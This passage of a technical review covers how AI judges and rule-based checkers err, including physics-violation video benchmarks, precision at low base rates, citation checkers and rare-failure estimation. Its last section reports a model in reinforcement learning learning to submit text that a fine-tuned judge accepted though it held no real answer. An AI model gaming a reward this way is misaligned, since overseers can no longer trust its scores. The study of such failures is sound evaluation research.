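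Steinmann and colleagues also gave newer vision-language models 24 example photographs per rule and asked them to classify 40 others. Claude Opus 4.7 reached a balanced accuracy of 75.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 74.8% and GPT-5.5 68.1%. Claude and GPT-5.5 did better on near-boundary negatives (80.5% and 74.3%) than on photographs that satisfied the rule (65.9% and 56.3%), so they did not share the classifiers' tendency to accept near misses. The models struggled partly because they had to discover the rule. For the rule about bottles, cups and pizzas, Claude described a related pattern but not the exact count. These results are therefore weak evidence of how well the models would apply a rule they were given.

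### Physical laws

Ordinary footage almost never breaks a physical law, so researchers have to create violations. Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2026) did so in *Principia* with pairs of objects that obey the same law. The motion of a single sliding block is hard to check because its acceleration depends on the scale of the scene, the frame rate and the friction of the ramp. But two blocks of different mass that slide down identical ramps from the same height must arrive together, whatever those values are.

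The researchers tested judges on real recordings and on videos from a physics simulator, which rendered both correct motion and deliberate violations. They avoided violations made by AI video generators because those videos often contain visual flaws that could reveal the answer. Each judge received the full video and a prompt about the phenomenon, and had to answer "pass" or "fail". The score is the share of correct verdicts. Random guessing would score 0.5 on average, and a judge that always answered "pass" would score the share of videos that are physically correct.

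| Scene | Relation that must hold | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights on two equal springs | Stretch is proportional to mass | 0.895 | 0.843 |
| Two blocks on equal ramps | They arrive together | 0.840 | 0.498 |
| Spheres launched from different heights | The higher one lands farther away | 0.665 | 0.517 |
| Balls dropped from different heights | Height is proportional to time squared | 0.644 | 0.489 |
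| Pendulums of different lengths | Period is proportional to the square root of length | 0.626 | 0.519 |
| Bouncing balls | Rebound is the same fraction of the drop | 0.594 | 0.439 |
| Balls striking blocks | The push depends on release height and block mass | 0.556 | 0.536 |
| Solid and hollow cylinders rolling | The hollow one takes longer by a set ratio | 0.465 | 0.517 |
| Average | | 0.661 | 0.545 |

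The smaller of two Qwen models averaged 0.541 and the larger 0.500. The lighter of the two Gemini models also scored higher than the other. Thozhiyoor and colleagues take the low scores to suggest that the models are limited by their architecture rather than their scale, but two pairs of models are weak evidence for that.

The judges may do better when they can check a relation without measuring timing or speed. Three of the four had their best result on the spring test, where a judge can compare the two extensions in a single frame once the weights have come to rest. Most of the other relations involve timing or speed. But every judge did poorly on the test of how far a ball pushed a block, which a judge could also measure by comparing the first and last frames.

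Some of the required measurements must also be precise. A solid cylinder has half the moment of inertia (resistance to being set spinning) of a thin-walled one with the same mass and radius. The thin-walled one therefore takes √((1 + 1)/(1 + ½)), or about 1.15, times as long to roll down the same slope. If its walls were thicker, the difference would be even smaller. A judge may know the law and still fail to measure a difference that small.

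### A test with a no-video baseline

In *TRAVL*, Motamed, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested judges on more varied scenes, including cooking, sports and vehicles. Their benchmark, ImplausiBench, contains 150 real videos and 150 generated ones. Each generated video starts from the first frame of a real one and then breaks a physical law, for example by showing an object vanish or pass through a solid surface. Both videos in a pair have the same multiple-choice question, with three plausible answers, three implausible ones and "none of the above", so random guessing gives 14.3% accuracy.

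To test for shortcuts, Motamed and colleagues asked language models to answer the questions without the video, and rewrote options that gave the answer away. After these revisions, GPT-4o's accuracy without the video was 22% on questions about implausible videos and 21.3% on questions about real ones, 7 or 8 points above guessing. On *Impossible Videos*, an earlier benchmark with five options, it had scored 51.2% without the video, about 31 points above the 20% expected from guessing.

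For the main results, judges answered an open question about whether the events looked real and why. People then decided whether each answer described the video correctly. The 14.3% chance level does not apply to these answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on all the real videos and 41.3% of the implausible ones. GPT-4o was right on 84.7% of the real videos and 32.7% of the implausible ones. Both models date from 2025 or earlier.

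LLaVA-NeXT, an open model, classified nearly every video as real. Motamed and colleagues first trained it on a mixture of plausible and implausible videos with ordinary fine-tuning, which used only the videos and questions. They also trained it on the mixture with their own method, TRAVL, which added components that link image patches within each frame and track each patch across frames.

| LLaVA-NeXT | Real: correct explanation | Implausible: correct explanation | Real: correct label | Implausible: correct label |
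|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 98.7% | 3.3% | 98.7% | 10.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 45.3% | 34.0% | 45.3% | 83.3% |
| TRAVL | 47.3% | 52.7% | 57.3% | 84.0% |

The rise from 3.3% to 52.7% came with an almost equal fall in accuracy on real videos. The average of the two was 51% before training and 50% after.

The labels are more favourable. The true-positive rate rose from 10% to 84%, the false-positive rate rose from 1.3% to 42.7%, and the average accuracy rose from 54% to 71%. Much of this change could still come from a lower threshold for calling a video implausible. If we assume that the judge's underlying implausibility score follows a bell curve of the same width for real and implausible videos, these rates imply that the centres of the two curves were 0.9 standard deviations apart before training and 1.2 after. The distance is also about 0.9 for ordinary fine-tuning, so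 any improvement in telling the videos apart came from TRAVL's extra components. This calculation is rough because the judge mislabelled only two real videos before training.

A judge could label the benchmark's videos by recognising the look of generated footage, because all the plausible videos are real and all the implausible ones are generated. Removing the video does not test whether a judge does this. A better control would be generated videos in which nothing impossible happens. The explanations offer some protection, because a judge can notice that a video is artificial without knowing which object vanished.

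### Agreement with people and missed violations

Developers often validate a judge by comparing its scores with human ratings. *EGO2ACT* (Irawan, Parlambang and colleagues, 2026) shows how a judge can pass such a comparison and still miss many violations. Its benchmark has 110 everyday tasks, such as packing a toothbrush and toothpaste into a travel case. Six video generators each produced three first-person videos per task from a photograph of the starting scene and a stated goal. The benchmark also includes three recordings of people succeeding at each task and three of people failing.

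The researchers' judge, built on Gemini 3.7 Flash, divides the goal into small steps. For each step, it checks whether the action starts, whether the interaction takes place and whether the intended result follows, stopping at the first check that fails. Four similar checks cover physics, including whether objects keep their identity and whether contact looks plausible. The final score is the square root of the product of the task and physics scores, so a very low value on either lowers the final score.

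The failed human recordings test whether a judge can detect task success, because they show similar hands, objects and rooms to the successful ones but the task isn't completed. The judge gave successes an average of 95.4 and failures 70.1. Human raters gave the failures 73.4, and the successes count as 100 because the researchers had already verified them. VideoScore, a judge trained to imitate human ratings of video quality, gave successes 87.5 and failures 88.2.

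Three annotators also rated 600 videos from 25 of the tasks. Irawan and colleagues report that their judge ranked the six generators in the same order as the annotators, except for one adjacent pair that was swapped. The Spearman correlation, which measures agreement between rankings, was 0.94. The scores in their main results give a lower correlation of about 0.77, perhaps because the judge's averages there cover the whole benchmark and the human averages cover only the 600 videos. With six generators, a few swaps change this correlation a lot. Across individual videos, the judge's scores correlated at 0.69 with the human ratings and differed from them by an average of 22 points out of 100.

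The physics scores show where much of the disagreement comes from.

| Videos | Physics score from people | Physics score from the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Successful human recordings | 100.0 | 98.1 |
| Failed human recordings | 94.1 | 91.6 |
| Kling v3 Pro | 64.2 | 88.9 |
| Seedance 2.0 | 63.0 | 91.1 |
| MiniMax H3 | 55.8 | 76.2 |
| Grok Imagine 1.5 | 47.9 | 79.4 |
| Wan 2.7 | 41.4 | 80.5 |
| Cosmos 3 | 5.2 | 38.8 |

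The judge's scores were within three points of the annotators' on human recordings, which obey physics because they are real, but averaged about 30 points too high on generated videos. Close agreement on real footage is therefore weak evidence that a judge can detect violations.

Irawan and colleagues confirmed the weakness by corrupting real recordings in controlled ways. The judge often detected violations visible within a frame, such as a duplicated object or one that had turned into something else, but it largely missed violations between frames, such as a short jump in time. The researchers advise treating its physics scores as optimistic.

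A judge can miss most violations and still rank generators correctly, because a ranking depends only on differences between averages. Suppose generator A violates physics in 60% of its clips and generator B in 40%, and the judge catches 30% of the violations from each and raises no false alarms. The measured rates are then 18% and 12% on average. With 330 independent clips from each generator, the number in this benchmark, the judge still puts A and B in the right order about 98% of the time. Averaging over clips reduces random error, and missing the same share of violations from every generator does not change their order.

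The ranking can be wrong when generators make different kinds of mistakes. Suppose the true violation rates are 40% for A and 60% for B. If the judge detects 50% of A's violations because they are visible within a frame, but only 10% of B's because they occur between frames, the reported rates are 20% for A and 6% for B, and B looks better despite having more violations. This may have happened in the physics scores, where people placed MiniMax 14 points above Wan, while the judge placed Wan 4 points above MiniMax. The cause is uncertain because the paper does not link this reversal to violations between frames, and the two sets of scores may cover different videos.

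Averaging does not help someone who uses the judge to reject individual clips. They need to know the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates for each kind of violation.

### Why judges miss what is in front of them

The simplest explanation for errors about motion is that the judge sees too few frames. A judge that receives one frame per second has only a 20% chance of receiving a frame that shows a fault lasting a fifth of a second. A jump is even harder to detect, because the object looks normal before and after it. The only sign is the distance between its positions, and when the frames are far apart, normal movement also covers large distances. Irawan and colleagues think the most direct way to improve the judge is to give it more closely spaced frames.

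The way models encode frames may add to the problem. Motamed and colleagues describe how many video models process each frame separately, often with the image encoder of CLIP or SigLIP, so information about motion can be lost before it reaches the language model. These models use vectors for individual patches, not just the single vector that an embedding judge compares. In their experiments, LLaVA-NeXT correctly explained 34.0% of implausible videos after ordinary fine-tuning. Linking patches within each frame raised this share to 42.7%, linking them along paths of motion raised it to 46.0%, and doing both raised it to 52.7%. The model was therefore missing information about single frames as well as about motion.

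Khan and colleagues found that a higher reasoning setting helped when the judge scored text answers one at a time, but not when it scored pictures, where a medium setting worked best. This may be because more reasoning cannot recover evidence that never reached the model, but their data do not establish the cause.

A judge can also perceive the evidence in an image and fail to use it. When it assesses a written answer about an image, it may follow the answer's description of the scene instead of the image. In *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They took correct answers and changed a visual detail, such as a colour or a count, while keeping the reasoning fluent. The judge had to choose the correct answer over the altered one, and guessing would succeed half the time. The researchers also asked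 the judge directly about the image. When the judge preferred the altered answer, they attributed the error to poor perception if it also got the direct question wrong, and to the influence of the text if it got the question right.

| Judge | Correct preference | Error, direct question wrong | Error, direct question right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.5% | 14.0% | 16.4% |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B | 76.6% | 9.4% | 14.1% |
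| Perception-Judge-Flex-7B | 85.7% | 6.7% | 7.6% |

The first two judges made more than half of their errors despite having answered the direct question correctly. This share probably overstates the influence of the text somewhat, because a judge can answer a direct question correctly by luck. The judges are also small, with about seven billion parameters, and the share may be different for larger ones.

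The same judges were more than 80% accurate when the altered answer also contained faulty reasoning, but their accuracy dropped by more than 10 points when only the visual detail was wrong. A judge can reject an answer with faulty reasoning from the text alone. A test whose wrong answers contain several kinds of error will therefore overestimate how well a judge checks answers against the image.

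Park and colleagues made the judge in the last row by further training on sets of three answers. They rewarded it for ranking the correct answer above one with a wrong visual detail, and that one above an answer with a second fault as well. Compared with Flex-Judge, errors despite a correct direct answer fell by nearly half, from 14.1% to 7.6%, while errors of perception fell from 9.4% to 6.7%. We would expect this if the training taught the judge to rely more on the images. But the altered answers in the test resemble those in the training data, so the judge could also have learned to recognise traces that such edits leave in the text. Running the trained judge without the images would show how much of its accuracy comes from those traces.

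## What changes when violations are rare

Half the cells in a crossed set are violations, and most of the other tests described so far also contain many by design. In actual use, violations may make up one in a hundred or fewer of the items a judge scores. Most of the judge's flags can then be wrong, even if it learned the rule well in training and its error rates are the same as in the test.

### From error rates to precision

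Suppose that 1% of 10,000 items break a rule, and that a judge has a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%.

| | Items | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Compliant items | 9,900 | 495 | 9,405 |
| All | 10,000 | 585 | 9,415 |

Precision, the share of flagged items that really are violations, is 90/585, or about 15%. With TPR and FPR for the two error rates and π for the base rate, the general formula is

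precision = TPR × π / [TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π)]

Catching every violation would raise precision to only 17%, because the 495 false alarms would remain. Halving the false-positive rate instead would raise precision to 27%.

Whether 15% is good enough depends on what happens to flagged items. A reviewer who reads only those items finds one violation in every 6.5, compared with one in 100 when reading at random, so the judge saves a lot of work. If the platform deletes flagged posts automatically, it removes 495 acceptable posts to catch 90 bad ones.

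### Why AUROC gives no warning

The AUROC, like the two error rates, does not depend on the base rate. If the judge's scores for violations and for compliant items follow bell curves of equal width, the error rates above imply an AUROC of about 0.98.

| Base rate | AUROC | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.98 | 95% |
| 10% | 0.98 | 67% |
| 1% | 0.98 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 0.98 | 2% |

On these curves, a stricter threshold that flags 0.7% of compliant items would raise the same judge's precision at a 1% base rate to 50%, but the judge would catch 68% of violations instead of 90%. The AUROC averages over all thresholds, so it doesn't show this trade-off either.

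### How strong a flag has to be

The formula for precision is simpler in terms of odds:

precision / (1 − precision) = (TPR / FPR) × π / (1 − π)

The likelihood ratio, TPR/FPR, is how many times more likely a violation is to be flagged than a compliant item. In the worked case it is 18. The odds of a violation are 1 to 99 before a flag, so they are 18 to 99 after it. For flags to be right half the time, the likelihood ratio has to be 99.

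*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) derives this requirement for the tools that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will commit violence before trial. The same arithmetic applies to any kind of flag.

| Base rate | Likelihood ratio for 50% precision | For 90% precision |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 81 |
| 5% | 19 | 171 |
| 2% | 49 | 441 |
| 1% | 99 | 891 |

Recalibrating a judge's scores doesn't make its flags more accurate. Developers often rescale the scores so that, for example, about 15% of the items with a score of 0.15 are violations. The new scores describe the uncertainty better, but Pollanen proves that if rescaling preserves the order of the scores, the likelihood ratio stays the same at every corresponding threshold, because the same items remain above it.

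Requiring two judges to flag an item can raise precision. If both have the error rates of the worked case and make their errors independently, the likelihood ratio is 18 × 18 = 324, and precision rises to 77%. But two judges that respond to the same related concept will share many false alarms, so the second will add little.

### Citation checkers

*HALLMARK* gives figures for detecting faulty bibliography entries, a task where false alarms are clearly harmful because each one means wrongly accusing an author of inventing or garbling a reference. Its 2,526 entries include faulty ones with 14 kinds of error, from invented papers to swapped author lists. The last column below assumes that 2% of entries in use are faulty.

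| Checker | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Precision at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 16.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% | 10.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% | 10.4% |
| Lookup of the document identifier | 21.8% | 4.3% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.0% | 10.0% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 2.6% |

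An entry flagged by DeepSeek-V3.2 is barely more likely to be faulty than one picked at random. The identifier lookup has the fewest false alarms but only moderate precision, because it also catches few faults. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash have similar precision, although their AUROCs differ widely (0.927 and 0.739). They differ in the share of faulty entries they miss, which is 8% for Sonnet and 50% for Flash.

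The 2% base rate is uncertain and may be too high. The company GPTZero found fabricated citations in 53 of the 4,841 papers (1.1%) accepted at a large machine-learning conference in 2025. Since a paper has many references, the share of fabricated entries must be much lower. But *HALLMARK* also counts real works cited with wrong details, which are probably more common than fabricated ones. If 0.5% of entries were faulty, the precision of Opus 4.7 would be 2.9%.

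Allowing a model to search databases did not solve the problem. With up to five searches per entry, GPT-5.1 caught 96.7% of faulty entries, but its false-positive rate rose to 47.8%, so the likelihood ratio was about 2. The model tended to flag an entry as soon as one database had no record of it, and every database lacks many real papers. In a test of this explanation, a simple program searched three databases for each title. Flagging entries missing from at least one database gave a false-positive rate of 72.9%. Flagging only entries missing from all three reduced that rate to 4.9%, but the true-positive rate fell from 83.5% to 25.1%, because a faulty entry that lists the wrong authors for a real paper still has a title the search can find.

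The best results came from a rule-based checker that passes only its undecided entries to a language model. With Sonnet 4.6 as the second stage, it caught 99.0% of faults with a false-positive rate of 3.7%. If 2% of entries were faulty, about 35% of the entries it flagged would be actual faults. But the same researchers developed the checker and the benchmark together, and they treat the checker's results as an upper bound.

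### How many clean cases a low rate requires

In the worked case, a precision of 50% requires a false-positive rate of at most 0.9/99, or 0.91%. To show that a judge meets this limit, a tester can run it on n compliant items and count the false alarms. If the true rate is p, the probability of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

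(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a judge raises no false alarms in 100 cases, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its false-alarm rate is below about 3%. Showing that the rate is below 0.91% takes about 330 cases without a false alarm. If the base rate were 0.1% instead of 1%, the equivalent test would take about 3,300 cases.

A good judge can easily fail this test. If its true false-positive rate is 0.5%, its precision in the worked case is 65%, but its chance of raising no false alarms in 330 cases is only 19%. Such a judge is more likely to pass a test that uses a larger sample and allows a few false alarms. With one false alarm, the bound is about 4.7/n, so the tester needs about 520 cases instead of 330.

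The clean cases should be a random sample of the compliant items in actual use, because the false-positive rate depends on the mix of easy and hard negatives. Labelling such a sample takes little work when violations are rare, because nearly every item is compliant and people need to check only the few items that the judge flags.

### What enriched test sets can measure

Measuring the true-positive rate is harder because it requires real violations. A random sample of 1,000 items with a 1% base rate contains about ten violations. If the judge catches nine of them, its true-positive rate could plausibly be from 60% to 98%. Testers therefore build a sample with a larger share of violations, for instance 500 known violations and 500 compliant items. A judge that catches 450 of the 500 violations has a true-positive rate between about 87% and 92%.

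Enriching a test set with violations makes misses measurable but inflates precision. On the set of 1,000, the judge from the worked case raises 25 false alarms and 450 correct flags, so its precision is 95%, compared with 15% in use. In *HALLMARK*'s main test set, about 54% of the entries are faulty and about 71% of GPT-5.1's flags are correct, compared with 4% at a 2% base rate. Evaluators can correct for this by taking only the two error rates from the enriched set and calculating precision with the base rate expected in use.

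This calculation fails if the added violations differ from those that occur in use. For example, if testers collect violations from items that an earlier judge flagged, the set will lack the violations that judge missed. A new judge that misses the same kinds of violations will then appear to catch nearly everything.

### Estimating how common violations are

Sometimes the aim is to measure how common violations are, without acting on individual flags. The share of flagged items is a poor estimate. In the worked case it is 5.85%, almost six times the true rate. But if we know the judge's error rates, we can correct for them. The flag rate is

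flag rate = TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π)

and solving for the base rate gives

π = (flag rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the worked case, this gives (5.85% − 5%) / (90% − 5%) = 1%, which is the true rate. Statisticians call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator.

The correction is sensitive to the false-positive rate because it subtracts that rate from the share of items flagged, and the two are nearly equal. Suppose the false-positive rate was 5% in testing but is really 5.5% in use. The judge then flags 6.35% of items, and the estimate becomes about 1.6% instead of 1%. If the rate is really 4%, the estimate is negative. An error in the true-positive rate changes the estimate much less. If that rate is really 80% instead of 90%, the estimate is still 0.9%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) shows more generally that small errors in the true-positive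 and false-positive rates affect the estimate in the proportion π to 1 − π, where π is the base rate. At a 1% base rate, an error in the false-positive rate matters 99 times as much as an equal error in the true-positive rate.

In practice, false-positive rates vary by far more than half a point. In *HALLMARK*, rewording the prompt changed a model's false-positive rate by 10 to 37 points. GPT-5.1's rate rose from 41.1% to 75.9% on a separate set of newer papers, many of which it could not have seen in training. Opus 4.7's rate rose from 7.2% in May 2026 to 15.4% in September on the same test set, apparently because the hosted service had changed. If 2% of entries were faulty, someone who corrected the September flags using the May false-positive rate and the September true-positive rate would estimate that about 12% were faulty.

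### What constrained maximum likelihood adds

Even without drift, correcting the judge's flag rate can give a less accurate estimate of the base rate than ignoring the judge. Suppose people label 1,000 random items. Counting the violations among them gives the base rate to within about 0.6 percentage points. If we instead use those labels to estimate the judge's false-positive rate, and then correct its flag rate on millions of other items, we get the base rate only to within about 1.6 points, because the extra verdicts don't reduce the uncertainty about the false-positive rate.

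Maximum likelihood uses the labels more efficiently. Shen and colleagues start with a small set of items with both human and judge labels, and a much larger set with judge labels only. They then choose the base rate, true-positive rate and false-positive rate that make the observed labels most probable. This combines the direct count of violations with the evidence from the judge.

Their formulas show that judge labels reduce the variance of the estimate much more when the judge's error rates are known. For the judge in the worked case, with 100 judge-only labels for every human one, knowing both error rates exactly would cut the variance to about one-fourteenth of what it is with human labels alone. If we have to estimate the error rates from the data, the variance falls by only 13%.

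Constrained maximum likelihood is a compromise. Shen and colleagues use the human-labelled items to calculate an interval that contains each error rate with 75% probability, assuming beforehand that all values are equally likely. The estimated error rates must fall inside these intervals, so a high flag rate cannot be attributed to an implausible false-positive rate. The intervals narrow as human labels accumulate.

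In tests on toxic comments and unsafe model responses, this reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods that treat all items alike. Grouping the items by the judge's confidence and estimating separate error rates for each group reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce.

These savings in labelling are useful, but the main weakness remains. In a simpler version that the researchers analyse, with fixed error rates, any mistake in those rates causes a bias that more data cannot remove. The method also assumes that the human-labelled items and the rest come from the same source. If a platform reuses last year's labels after its content has changed, the intervals may exclude the true error rates.

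### Errors that differ by type of violation

An overall error rate can combine very different rates of missed violations and false alarms. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) studied AI office assistants that store past emails and may later reveal them to the wrong person. Claude Sonnet 3.5, now an old model, judged whether each response was safe. The researchers compared its verdicts with human labels on 855 pairs of responses, each pair answering the same message once with access to memory and once without. On the responses written with memory, the judge caught 175 of the 177 violations but also raised 112 false alarms, so only 61% of the responses it flagged were violations (its precision).

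| Type of violation | Real violations | False alarms | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | 62 | 95 | 12.0% | 39% |
| Authorization | 64 | 26 | 3.3% | 68% |
| Consistency | 40 | 8 | 1.0% | 80% |
| Appropriateness | 16 | 3 | 0.4% | 80% |

False alarms explain why the judge was much less precise about confidentiality violations than authorization violations. The base rate does not, since the two types were about equally common. In some cases, the judge flagged a student's own records, sent to that student, as a leak, because it detected personal data in the reply without checking whose data it was. Inappropriate responses were the rarest type of violation, but precision was high because false alarms were even rarer. However, 15 flags are too few for a reliable figure.

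These errors also distort the study's main comparison. The judge labeled 13% of responses without memory and 34% of responses with memory as unsafe, an increase of 20 percentage points. Humans labeled 10% and 21% as unsafe, an increase of 11 points. The judge exaggerated the effect of memory because its false-positive rate was 4.5% on responses without memory and 16.5% on those with it.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues' other main finding is that violations increase as memory accumulates. They argue that the judge's errors could not have created this trend because the errors do not depend on how much is stored. But the judge sometimes reported a leak when another person's data was in the retrieved memory and not in the response, and a fuller memory may provide more opportunities for that mistake. Measuring the false-positive rate separately at each memory length would show whether the errors depend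 on it. A second experiment, on agents that use a computer, independently supports the trend. A program searched the agents' output for planted passwords, and violations again increased with memory length.

For their stress test, the researchers chose harmless messages on which at least one memory system had already produced a violation in a pilot run, so they warn that the absolute rates do not estimate how often violations occur in deployment.

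### Making rare failures common enough to count

When failures are very rare, even a perfect judge is not enough, because a sample of practical size may contain none. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites an evaluation in which a version of OpenAI's o4-mini showed no misgrading in 2,800 runs. By the 3/n rule, the true rate could still be about 0.1%.

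Their method estimates how often a language model fails after training meant to make the failure rarer. In their main example, the model should compare two secret codes in a way that always takes the same time, because the timing of a plain comparison can leak information. The method has three steps.

1. Amplify. The researchers compare the probabilities that the original and the retrained model give to each possible next token, and push them in the opposite direction to the training. If M is the original model and N the retrained one, the new probabilities are proportional to p_M × (p_M / p_N)^α. Setting α to −1 gives the retrained model, 0 gives the original, and larger values make the suppressed failure more common.
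2. Locate. They generate unlabelled outputs at many values of α and measure how far the probabilities have moved from the original model's. From this they estimate where failures are common but have not yet begun to level off.
3. Estimate. They label 1,024 outputs at the chosen value. The share of failures gives the rate there. The token probabilities of the failed outputs show how quickly the rate changes with α, and the researchers extend this trend in a straight line, on a logarithmic scale, back to the model they care about.

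In the main example, 124 of the 1,024 amplified outputs were failures. In 37 of 41 test cases, the estimate was within a factor of three of the rate measured directly with a much larger sample. The method worked for rates down to about one in 100,000.

The straight line is an assumption, and it sometimes fails. One estimate was about eight times too low and another five times too high. Estimates tend to be too high when the labelled outputs come from a point where failures are already levelling off. Importance sampling avoids the straight line by weighting each amplified failure by how likely the target model is to produce the same output. It was more accurate when failures took a single form. But when the amplified model rarely produced the forms of failure typical of the target model, its estimate could be far too low, in one case by a factor of about 77.

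The method also requires the token probabilities of both models, which outsiders usually cannot get for commercial systems. Reichherzer and colleagues tested it only on short pieces of code from one eight-billion-parameter model, and they used a parser or a set of executable tests to identify failures.

A learned judge in that role could cause large errors. Suppose 12% of amplified outputs are failures and the true rate in the target model is one in 100,000. With the error rates from the worked case, 29% of the flagged outputs would be false alarms. False alarms do not become rarer as the amplification decreases, so they flatten the estimated trend. If the judge's errors are otherwise random and the true trend is a straight line, the final estimate would be almost 30 times too high.

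## Rule-based checks on answers, code and text

The parser and executable tests that Reichherzer and colleagues used are rule-based checks, programs that compute whether an item meets a stated condition. They apply the same condition to every item, but that condition may differ slightly from what the user intended.

### How the checks work and where they err

An answer checker for mathematics finds the final answer in a response, removes its formatting, converts it into an expression and compares it with a reference answer. If the reference is 1/3 and the response ends in 12/36, their difference is zero, so the checker accepts the answer. A correct answer can still fail because of its form. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, describe a question whose reference answer is the angle π/4. The checker rejected a model's answer of 45°, which is the same angle.

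A checker's settings can greatly affect which answers it accepts. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatic checkers. In one study, four configurations of widely used answer checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the reference. One checker also accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more, which is consistent with a tolerance of one part in 10,000.

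Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones, so they give no direct evidence about other inputs. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) used a task in which a function must merge intervals that overlap or touch. One test supplied the intervals 1–2 and 2–3 and expected 1–3. A faulty function that also merged 1–2 with 3–4, which do not touch, passed every test in the set because none contained such a gap.

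Test suites often check too few cases. According to Gupta and Joshi, measured pass rates on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, fell by up to 19 to 29% when its tests were expanded about 80-fold. But added tests can also reject correct programs. On another set, MBPP, the original tests accepted 15.3% of the programs that extended tests rejected, and on inspection only about half of those programs were wrong.

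Format checks test a visible property of a text. The instructions in IFEval, a widely used test of instruction following, include writing a minimum number of words and avoiding commas, and a program counts the words or searches for a comma. The verdict is right as long as the program tests exactly what the instruction requires. Suppose an instruction requires three bullet points, and the program counts only lines that start with an asterisk. A response with three points marked by hyphens follows the instruction but fails the check.

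Researchers have to look for such hidden requirements deliberately. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) used programs to check word counts, capital letters and required words. A language model then reviewed the failures, and the researchers excluded from their diagnosis any that depended on a requirement missing from the instruction. Gozel tried to trace every test in a second, hidden set to a sentence in the task description and found no matching sentence for two of them. One of the two required the interval function to leave its input list unchanged.

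### Answer checkers and learned judges on fixed answers

An answer checker can reject a correct answer (a false rejection) or accept a wrong one (a false acceptance). Research on training usually calls these false negatives and false positives. Huang and colleagues measured both kinds of error for three popular rule-based checkers and a range of learned judges. They collected 8,000 answers from several models to questions in four mathematics datasets, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer matched the reference answer. Two people labelled another 1,000 answers, and GPT-4o agreed closely with them.

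The table gives the share of correct answers that each rule-based checker accepted. The answers came from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the strongest model in the comparison. The last column is from a separate test on general science.

| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verl | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% | 35% |
| Qwen-Math | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% | 58% |
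| Hugging Face | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% | 47% |

Almost all the answers that the checkers accepted were correct, at least 98% in every column. Their main error was rejecting correct answers. The paper's headline figure, that 86% of correct answers were accepted on average, applies only to the Verl checker, which mostly compares strings. The other two checkers can interpret mathematical notation and averaged 92 to 93% on mathematics.

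False rejections became more common as the models producing the answers became stronger. Huang and colleagues attribute this to hard questions that only the stronger models can solve, whose answers tend to be more complex. If so, even a checker that treats all models' answers alike will wrongly reject more answers from a strong model, because that model gets more of the questions right on which the checker is unreliable. Anyone comparing models with such a checker will underestimate the better ones.

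Learned judges accepted many of the correct answers that the rules had rejected. Some small judges did worse than the rules when used alone, partly because they overcomplicated easy comparisons. On DeepScaleR, a judge with 1.5 billion parameters accepted 77% of the correct answers, compared with 94% for the Hugging Face checker. When the judge saw only the answers that the checker had rejected, the two together accepted 97% of the correct answers, and 98.6% of the answers they accepted were correct.

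### When the checker supplies the reward

In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a checker rewards the ones it accepts, and training makes answers like them more likely. Huang and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model this way with different checkers. Some checkers combined a rule with a learned judge, which reviewed the answers the rule had rejected. The three judges were a 1.5-billion-parameter model without further training, the same model after fine-tuning on about 20,000 examples of correct verdicts, and general-verifier, which another group had trained.

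| Source of reward | Mathematics, trained on DeepScaleR | Mathematics, trained on Skywork-OR1 | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 41.0% | 41.0% | 36.4% |
| Rule | 55.0% | 58.7% | 41.4% |
| Rule and original small judge | 57.3% | not tested | not tested |
| Rule and general-verifier | 57.0% | 60.6% | 45.0% |
| Rule and fine-tuned small judge | 55.6% | 55.5% | 35.9% |

Reducing false rejections helped. The original judge added 2.3 points on DeepScaleR, and the advantage persisted with longer training. In science, where the rule accepted fewer than half of the correct answers, general-verifier added 3.6 points.

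The fine-tuned judge was more accurate than the original on fixed data but worse as a source of reward. After about 450 steps of training on DeepScaleR, the judge's rewards rose sharply, while GPT-4o's assessment of the same answers fell. The model had learned to submit text that the judge accepted even though it contained no real answer. The table shows the best point of each run, so it understates the damage. In science, even the best result was slightly below the model's starting score.

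The problem did not show up on fixed data because nobody had selected those answers for their ability to fool the judge, as training does. An error that affects one answer in 10,000 hardly changes a judge's accuracy, but once the model produces such an answer, the reward makes the model more likely to repeat it.

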